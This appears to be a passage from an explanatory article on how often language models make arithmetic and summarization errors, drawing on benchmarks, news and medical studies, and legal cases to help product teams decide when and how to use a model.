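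In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons, the small units whose outputs the model combines, and described the model's arithmetic method as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to simple patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many of these neurons each add a little support for 158, and together they usually make it the most likely answer.

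About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling to zero. On problems the model got wrong, many heuristics applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

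These two accounts are compatible, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to the dial with a period of 2. Neither account describes the column method that children learn or simple recall of memorized sums. Both studies used numbers short enough to fit in one token, so they provide less evidence about sums of longer numbers. A commercial model shows signs of something similar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an online review of the paper describes components that work like entries in a lookup table. One responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favors answers ending in 5.

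### Why wrong answers are often close

A model that works out the size of an answer and its last digit partly separately can get both right and still get the digits in between wrong. ChatGPT's wrong answer to 71,786 × 21,638 in 2023 is consistent with this, since its first three and last two digits were right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites earlier work that found some parts of a model estimating size and others handling remainders.

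An October 2026 study of wrong answers to multiplication problems tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

Some models' wrong digits follow a pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match the correct one in this way. The effect was weaker in two related Qwen models (about 68% and 70%) and absent in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one.

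Suppose a customer orders 48 items at $76 each, and an assistant gives the total as $3,608. The correct total is $3,648, so the answer is 1.1% too low. The two quickest checks a person could make would both miss the error. Rounding 48 up to 50 gives $3,800, which is close enough to seem right, and 8 × 6 ends in 8, as the wrong total does. A wildly wrong total might do less harm because people would be more likely to notice it.

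The 1.1% figure comes from one small model that was wrong on nearly half the problems, so a designer shouldn't assume that a large model's rare errors are equally small. Some near misses also matter a great deal. Ni's survey reports that when a subtraction has a negative result, models often get the number right but omit the minus sign, which could make a loss look like a profit.

### Whether written-out working solves the problem

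Written-out reasoning should help with arithmetic because it lets a model start with the units, as people do, and refer back to each carry. It also breaks hard problems into easy ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes how a model that can multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add can also multiply a two-digit number by a single digit, for example by working out 7 × 36 as 7 × 3 × 10 + 7 × 6, or 210 + 42 = 252. Without such steps, language models generally can't multiply long numbers.

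*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) supports this with experiments on small models. Writing the answer backwards, units first, helped them multiply a long number by a single digit. When both numbers were long, it made little difference unless the models also wrote out the intermediate products.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports the best result without tools. In the paper, a problem's difficulty is the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 4 × 4 = 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100, equivalent to two five-digit numbers with no zeros. It began to fail only at about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It took over an hour for each set of problems, while other models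 took minutes, and produced at least ten times as many tokens, presumably because it worked the products out at length.

GPT-5.4 did less well in the same study. The curve Balter and colleagues fitted to its results implies that it correctly multiplies two three-digit numbers over 99% of the time, if none of the digits is zero. The figure falls to about 68% for two four-digit numbers and about 12% for a four-digit and a five-digit number. Models have improved a lot since 2023, when GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right, but accuracy still drops quickly once the numbers exceed a certain size.

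More reasoning can make a model less accurate. Ni compared Gemini 3 at its minimal and high reasoning settings on 44 kinds of numerical task, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between formats. The high setting raised accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on shorter numbers from 92.5% to 86.4%. It also used 21 times as many tokens per request.

The (1 − p)ⁿ formula suggests one possible reason. Reasoning replaces one hard step with many easy ones. If a long product takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it gets the product right 98% of the time, far more often than if it wrote the answer straight away. But for a short sum that the model nearly always gets right in one step, the extra steps mainly add chances to go wrong. The formula ignores that a model may correct mistakes as it reasons, so it may be too pessimistic about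 long calculations.

Written-out reasoning therefore makes errors much rarer on hard calculations, but these results don't show that it eliminates them. All of the large models in these studies are older than the flagship models of December 2026. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the newest ones that Ni and Balter and colleagues tested came out by April 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a team would have to measure their error rates on its own product's calculations. On an ordinary invoice, a current model that can write out its reasoning will probably be right nearly every time. Whether that is good enough depends on how many invoices there are and who checks them.

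### Correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers

A model can also calculate correctly and still give the wrong figure because it used the wrong formula, unit or input. A calculator would not catch these errors. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $80 and sells it for $100. The profit is 20% of the selling price, which is the margin, and 25% of the cost, which is the markup. If a model is asked for the margin and answers 25%, it has divided correctly but used the wrong formula. The unit is wrong if a table gives revenue in thousands of dollars and the model reads it as dollars, and the input is wrong if the model uses last year's revenue to answer a question about this year's.

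Balter and colleagues tested part of this by presenting the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. The models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they often got the products wrong. With clean input, then, the errors came mainly from computing. But each image showed a single, neatly rendered problem, and a scanned invoice or a crowded spreadsheet gives a model more opportunities to pick the wrong number.

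Ni's survey describes a 2024 experiment in which some models' performance fell by up to 65% when researchers added an irrelevant number to school-level word problems. In Ni's own tests, newer models differed widely in how well they handled numbers in context. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on bare number tasks (82.2% to 76.6% on shorter numbers), but on questions about lists of numbers it scored only 33.9%, compared with 98.3% for GPT-5.4.

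A team that chooses a model for its arithmetic scores could end up with one that is worse at finding the right figures. Running the calculation in code prevents most arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a number that the model took from the wrong row. The same mistake can put a wrong figure into a summary that involves no calculation.

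## How summaries depart from their sources

Language models make faithfulness errors when they summarize documents, and some are serious. This happens even though summarizing should be easier for a model than recalling an obscure fact, because it can read the answer in the text. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarize a paper on poetry and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a qualitative study of poems that two community groups wrote in workshops. It didn't look at memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in it.

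Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the full text or only the title. A model with only the title has to write the "summary" from memory, and is as likely to guess as it is about any other little-known fact. The same thing can happen in a product when a link fails to open or a scanned file contains no readable text, so an assistant should check that the model has received the document before asking it for a summary.

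### Types of error

The most obvious error is to contradict the source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, contains several examples. When a Lithuanian broadcaster asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini wrote that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking.

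A summary can also add things that aren't in the source, as Claude did with the 27%. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the assistant Perplexity attributed one quotation to a trade union and another to the city council, but the BBC couldn't find either in the cited articles or anywhere else.

Leaving something out can be just as misleading. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on one of the broadcaster's comedy segments but left out that it was satire, so a reader would have taken a joke for news.

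Some summaries keep a statement but drop the words that limit it. In a response to the BBC, Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned only their sale and supply. Illingworth now sees this type of error, such as reporting a correlation as a cause, more often than outright invention.

Finally, a model may garble a name, date, figure or quotation. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to President Zelensky, although the article it cited gave the right name. Claude's summary of the poetry paper gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018. The Birmingham answer changed a union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Apple suspended its automatic summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after similar mistakes.

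These types of error need different checks. A checker can find contradictions, additions and garbled names by comparing each statement in the summary with the source. A missing qualification is harder to spot because the source contains a similar but narrower statement. Omissions are hardest to find because the checker has no statement to look up. Someone has to read the source and decide what matters in it, which is much of the work of writing a summary.

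### How Vectara measures faithfulness

The best-known measurements come from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Since 2023 it has published a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain material that the source doesn't support.

Vectara gives each model the same private set of texts. The prompt tells the model to write a concise, factual summary no longer than 20% of the original, using only information in the passage and making no inferences. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it can't summarize the text.

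A detector called HHEM then compares each summary with its source and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, but it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know an answer.

Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate, the share of texts that the model summarized. Suppose a model declines the 100 hardest texts out of 1,000, and the detector flags 45 of the other 900 summaries. Its hallucination rate is 5%. If it had also summarized the hard texts and the detector had flagged 55 of those summaries, the rate would have been 10%. To limit this problem, Vectara listed only models with an answer rate of at least 95% among its 25 best.

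The method treats a summary with one small slip the same as one that is mostly invented. It also doesn't count omissions, so a model that copied one unimportant sentence from each text would have a hallucination rate near zero, even though its summaries would be useless. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which would reveal summaries that short, but not a summary of normal length that leaves out the main point.

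Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the detector and a program that corrects hallucinations. It recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on them.

### What happened when the texts got harder

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* originally used about 1,000 short texts. By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates below 1%, and so many models had similar scores that the test no longer separated them well. Later that year Vectara replaced the texts with more than 7,700 new ones on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 English words). About half are fairly simple, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a manual on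 how a chip's pins control its startup.

Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason before they answer, had rates above 10%. Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25, while its much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 3.3%. As Vectara expected, rates were higher for complex texts and generally rose with length.

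CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures, from May 2026. They predate the flagship models of December 2026, but show that the newer models of that spring still had high hallucination rates.

| Model | Texts | Date of figures | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | original, short | August 2025 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | new, up to 32,000 tokens | late 2025 | 3.3% |
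| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | new, up to 32,000 tokens | late 2025 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | new, up to 32,000 tokens | May 2026 | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | new, up to 32,000 tokens | May 2026 | 12.0% |

Vectara's announcement doesn't explain why a small model would beat a flagship. Reasoning models may draw more conclusions from a text, which the prompt forbids even if the conclusions are correct. They may also write summaries with more claims, each of which could be wrong. A team can't assume that the most capable model will write the most faithful summaries. If it mainly needs short summaries of ordinary documents, it should include a smaller, cheaper model in its tests.

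### Disagreement about what counts as an error

If reasoning models are losing points for correct inferences, some of the "hallucinations" may be harmless. But suppose a medical note records that a patient takes metformin, and the summary describes the patient as having diabetes. Many readers would accept this because metformin is a standard diabetes drug, but it could be wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

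Bao and colleagues, most of whom work at Vectara, used two labels for borderline cases when people labeled the summaries in FaithBench. An addition was "benign" if it wasn't in the passage but common knowledge or simple reasoning supported it well enough for a reader to accept it. Wording was "questionable" if some people would call it a hallucination and others wouldn't. Many of the annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations, so the disagreement isn't just a result of careless labeling. A single hallucination rate doesn't show which of these borderline cases its makers counted.

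FaithBench also shows that detectors can be unreliable on difficult cases. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, and compared the detectors' classifications with the human labels. The best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones) of 62%, where random guessing would give 50%. Detectors do better on ordinary summaries, many of which are easy to judge, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one as a live filter.

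Changing the judge can change the scores a great deal. Vectara also helped develop FaithJudge, in which a language model assesses a summary after seeing human verdicts on other summaries of the same text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 12.52% for o3-mini-high, compared with 0.8% on the old leaderboard. The two tests use different mixes of tasks, so the judge alone may not account for the gap. Still, a designer shouldn't take 0.8% to mean that fewer than one summary in a hundred will contain an error. The leaderboard is better for choosing which models to try than for predicting how many errors a product will make.

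### Summaries that make research sound more general

A clinical trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged patients. A summary that shortens this to "the drug lowers blood pressure" turns a result about those patients into a claim about everyone. The wording is close to the source's, so a hallucination detector may well miss the error, but a doctor or patient could make a bad decision because of it.

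Illingworth describes a 2025 study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader generalizations than the texts did. The researchers also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three of the models with summaries of the same articles by experts. The models' summaries were nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain broad generalizations.

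Any short summary has to leave out some detail, which is why the comparison with experts is useful. If lack of space were the only cause, we would expect experts to overgeneralize about as much as the models. Newer models did worse overall than older ones, so this is another error that doesn't reliably disappear as models advance. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception and stayed close to the originals. However, a Claude model invented the 27% a year later, so a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about other kinds of error.

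A 2026 study that Illingworth also cites measured how often summaries present a reported association as a cause. The researchers tested six models on 100 peer-reviewed articles and found the problem less often when they added safeguards to the prompt. A team building a product that summarizes research could sensibly instruct the model to keep the population studied, the size of the effect and the author's caution about causes. The team should then test whether the model does so, since an instruction can't guarantee accuracy.

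### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The EBU study tested finished assistants on the kinds of questions people ask them, whereas leaderboards test a single step under controlled conditions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

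The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Counting smaller issues as well, the figure was 81%. The overall result depends heavily on Gemini:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue. Sourcing issues also include answers that gave no source, which is a fault in a news product but doesn't mean the content was wrong. For a designer who wants to know how often the content was wrong, the share of answers with accuracy issues is more useful. It was 20% overall and between 18% and 22% for each of the four assistants.

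Even the 20% includes failures other than bad summarizing. To answer a news question, an assistant has to find articles, choose among them and combine them, and it can fail at any step. Copilot relied on a 2006 article when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It may have summarized that article perfectly. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

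The assistants did worst on changing stories and disputed topics. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them, even though the assistant only had to copy the text.

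The assistants refused to answer only 17 times across a larger set of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had given an explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew yet.

The broadcasters marked the answers themselves and have a stake in the results, since they worry about losing readers to assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Other journalists might have counted fewer errors as significant. But the report prints many of the errors next to the original wording, and even a lenient marker would fault examples such as the fentanyl tariffs.

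The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier. Between the two rounds, its share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the rounds used different versions of the assistants and slightly different methods.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the participating German broadcaster DW, says the organizers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 figures. Those figures describe assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's assistants may do considerably better, so the figures are now most useful as a list of things to test.

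### Summaries of hospital records

A hospital record is harder to summarize than a news article because it may contain hundreds of notes by different people, some of them out of date. A mistake can also affect a patient's treatment. In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint on IP Insights, a summarizing tool built into the patient records of a seven-hospital group. The tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results.

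The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. Checking every statement by hand would have taken too long, so they built a detector that splits a summary into single facts and looks for support for each one. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with doctors on about 97% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

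The headline's "twelve percent of time" is the share of facts the detector flagged, not the share of summaries with a problem. Each summary contained about 60 facts, so the detector flagged an average of seven per summary. If the flags were spread at all evenly, nearly every summary had at least one.

The true rate could be a few percentage points higher or lower, because a detector that disagrees with doctors on 3% of facts could produce a noticeable part of an 11.79% rate through false alarms, or miss a similar number of real errors. Five summaries are also a small sample for testing a detector. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the flagged facts would have mattered to a patient.

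The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Information that appeared only in the unused notes could not reach the summary, although hospital notes repeat one another so much that the share of important information missed may be well below 94%. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who opened the same record could therefore read different accounts of the patient, and a hospital that checked one summary would learn little about the next.

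The doctors seem to have noticed the problem. In the researchers' survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

Other medical studies have found much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences of clinical notes written by language models under 18 set-ups. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate was 3.45%.

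If errors are independent and 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one. A team should therefore check whether a supplier's quoted rate is per sentence or per document.

Omissions were also the more common problem in early tests of GPT-4. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant clinical information. Hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions mostly concerned the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors were minor, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, but three had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse. Knowing where errors cluster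 can help designers direct reviewers to the sections that most need checking.

### How models compare with human summarizers

A model's error rate alone can't show whether a team should use it, because people make mistakes in summaries too. Several medical studies have compared summaries by models and by people, with mixed results.

The study most favorable to models, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested "one-liners", the very short descriptions that emergency doctors use to introduce a patient. Physicians rated one-liners without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them, and they gave the model's versions higher scores for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. This is fairly strong evidence because the blinded raters couldn't favor their own profession. But the researchers had built a system that selected relevant notes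 and showed the model examples to imitate, and they tested it on past records. A general assistant given a pasted record might do less well.

Models also tend to write more plainly. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that researchers at Stony Brook University found AI better than doctors at writing simple, concise care plans for patients leaving the hospital. Patients are more likely to follow a plan they understand, though a simple plan can still be wrong or incomplete.

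*Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared human and AI summaries meant to capture a patient's values and circumstances as well as the medical facts. The human-written summaries were more correct and more focused on the patient, and the models more often added information that wasn't in the conversation. People may have done better here because deciding what matters to a particular patient takes more judgment than writing a one-liner, which has a fixed form and an agreed purpose.

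Many hospitals have a doctor edit the model's draft. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial covering 384 discharges, in which doctors used the model's text in their final summary 57% of the time. The main concern was missing details, which are harder for a doctor to notice when editing a draft than the details it includes.

A pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that editing can miss other errors too. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. A team that measures its summarizer's accuracy by how little people edit the summaries could therefore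 overestimate it, because the editors may trust the drafts too much.

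## Deciding whether the model should do the task

Language models are still suitable for some tasks despite these errors, since an awkward phrase in a draft email does far less harm than an invented allergy in a hospital record. A designer has to decide task by task. Four questions help, and they are worth asking in this order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Can deterministic code do the task exactly? If so, the model shouldn't do it.
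2. How often does the model get the product's own cases wrong?
3. How much harm does an error do if nobody catches it?
4. Is the model's output still better than the alternative, such as showing people the source itself?

### Tasks that code can do exactly

Code can do a task exactly if someone can write down the rule and a program can read the inputs. Totaling invoices, calculating sales tax, sorting, and counting the days between two dates nearly always meet both conditions. Judging whether a customer's complaint is sarcastic doesn't, because nobody can write down the rule. Code can total a photographed receipt only after something has extracted the figures from the image.

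When code can do the task, the team doesn't need to measure the model's error rate. A model that gets 99.9% of totals right is still worse than a formula that gets all of them right and costs almost nothing to run.

Many requests need both calculation and explanation. Code can compute the two totals needed to answer "Why did our travel costs rise in March?", but it can't explain the rise. *Don't let the LLM do the math* (Copes, 2026) describes a product that splits the work this way to recommend combinations of online services for running an app. Code filters the services, calculates the monthly cost and ranks the results, and the language model only writes the explanation. If the model is unavailable, customers still get their report, without the explanation.

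When code supplies the prices a page displays and the model writes only the explanation, the ranking and the totals are protected, and those are what customers act on. Copes argues that an invented price in the explanation therefore wouldn't matter. This goes a little too far, because a reader who sees $40 in the table and $47 in the paragraph below it has to guess which is right.

### Measuring errors on the product's own cases

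If code can't do the task, the team needs to know how often the model fails at it. The best test cases are real requests from users, including awkward ones such as a badly scanned document or a question with no answer. Someone should write down what a correct answer must contain before seeing the model's attempt, because a fluent answer can make a marker more lenient.

The model should have the same instructions, tools and effort setting in the test as in the product. For example, letting a model run code can remove most of its addition errors.

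The team should also run each case several times. Two assistants could each answer 100 questions five times and get 80% of the answers right, but a stable one would get the same 20 questions wrong every time, while an erratic one would have a one-in-five chance of getting any question wrong on each run. The team can look for what the stable assistant's 20 questions have in common and stop giving it that kind of question. This wouldn't work for the erratic assistant, which could get any question wrong and would get all five answers right on only about a third of them (0.8⁵).

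Sometimes a test turns up no errors at all. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n independent cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p, equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3.

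| Cases tested, all correct | Error rate the test can't rule out | Errors in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The test cases need to be independent. Running the same 60 questions five times doesn't produce 300 independent cases, and 300 invoices from the same supplier aren't independent either, because a model that can read one can probably read them all.

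A test that finds errors also leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. If the model gets 15 of 300 cases wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but it could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%.

### What to ask of a published rate

A team can save time by using a published error rate instead of running its own tests, but this is only safe if the team knows what counted as an error, which models and settings the researchers used, how hard the questions were, and how many times they asked each one. Two British studies from 2026 show how much these details matter.

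Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID. One of its five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot should give materially the same answer on different days and across different wordings of the question.

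Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. A researcher testing that model on only one day could have recorded it as right or wrong, depending on the day.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate for civic questions in general, but the study repeated them daily, so it is good evidence that answers can change. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, also found inconsistent answers when it tested models on questions about public services. Its director of research, Elena Simperl, called the inconsistency high and recommended keeping answers close to official sources.

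In the other study, the technology firm Saturn tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. It marked an answer as correct only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported in September that the chatbots failed 57% of the time.

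Under that standard, many of the failures were omissions. Of the failed answers, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures. If that share holds for the headline failure rate, about 3.5% of all answers contained an invented rule.

An omission can still be serious, since someone who isn't told about a deadline may miss it. A designer could catch many omissions with a checklist of what each answer must contain, but would need to compare the answer with the official text to catch an invented rule.

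Results also varied widely around the average. The models passed 54% of the easiest questions and only 12% of the hardest. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39%. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the performance of a product that uses one good model for simple questions. Saturn also serves more than 750 financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general chatbots. The strict marking is defensible for financial advice, but readers who see only "57% wrong" will probably imagine errors more serious than a missing figure.

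### The harm of an error that escapes

Whether a model should do a task depends on both its error rate and the harm each error would cause. The best-known ruling on who pays for such errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page explaining the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

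Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

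This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also failed to provide the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defense. The case may not be an example of hallucination, though people often cite it as one. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older program that returned stored answers.

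On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar conclusion about a product that does use a language model. It held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Heaton (2026) explains in *You can't blame the AI* that the overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the cited sources. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves.

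The law will vary by country, but a team would be unwise to assume that a disclaimer passes the cost of errors to its users. Regulators and insurers are making businesses pay as well, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

A team also can't count on users to notice mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the Open Data Institute's finding that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they trust the system more than their own judgment. In Saturn's tests, the wrong answers were as fluent and authoritative as the right ones, so they may have shown few signs of error.

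### Comparing the model with the alternative

The model's output also has to be better than what people would otherwise get, which is often the source itself. If Air Canada's chatbot had only shown Moffatt the bereavement page, there would have been no false statement to rely on. Showing the source works well when it is short and clear, but badly for a hospital record with hundreds of notes, where the realistic alternative to the model is a summary by a doctor who also makes mistakes.

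A simple inequality brings the estimates together. The model is worth using for a task if:

e(1 − d)L + c < b

Here e is the error rate and d is the share of errors that the product's checks catch, so an error escapes in e(1 − d) of uses. L is the average loss per escaped error. The checking cost per use is c, which should include redoing the work when a check finds an error. The benefit per use is b, measured against the best alternative. If that alternative is reading the source and the model saves someone three minutes, b is the value of those three minutes.

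Suppose that the model is wrong 5% of the time and the checks catch 60% of the errors. An error then escapes in 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of uses. If checking costs $0.30 per use and the benefit is $2, the condition becomes:

0.02 × L + 0.30 < 2

The model is therefore worth using only while the average loss is below $85. These figures are invented, but they make it easy to see which changes would help most:

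| Situation | e | d | c | Highest acceptable L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 60% | $0.30 | $85 |
| No checks | 5% | 0% | $0 | $40 |
| Much better but costlier checks | 5% | 90% | $1.00 | $200 |
| More accurate model | 1% | 60% | $0.30 | $425 |
| True error rate at the top of the plausible range | 8% | 60% | $0.30 | $53 |

The last row shows why sample size matters. A team that found 15 errors in 300 cases and expects to lose $70 per escaped error would go ahead based on its best estimate of 5%, but that would be the wrong decision if the true rate were 8%.

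L is an average over all escaped errors, including the many that nobody acts on. If every wrong answer led to a payment like Air Canada's, L would be far above the limit. If one in ten did and the others cost nothing, L would be about $81 (ignoring the exchange rate), just under the limit. The award doesn't include the time Air Canada's staff spent on the dispute.

The same figures give the penalty an assistant should face for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application and its users, both of which a product team knows. With L at $85, a right answer gains $1.70, the benefit minus the checking cost. A wrong answer causes an average loss of 0.4 × $85 = $34, or $32.30 after subtracting that $1.70. This is 19 times the gain, so the penalty is 19 points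 and the matching confidence target is 95%.

### What the sum leaves out

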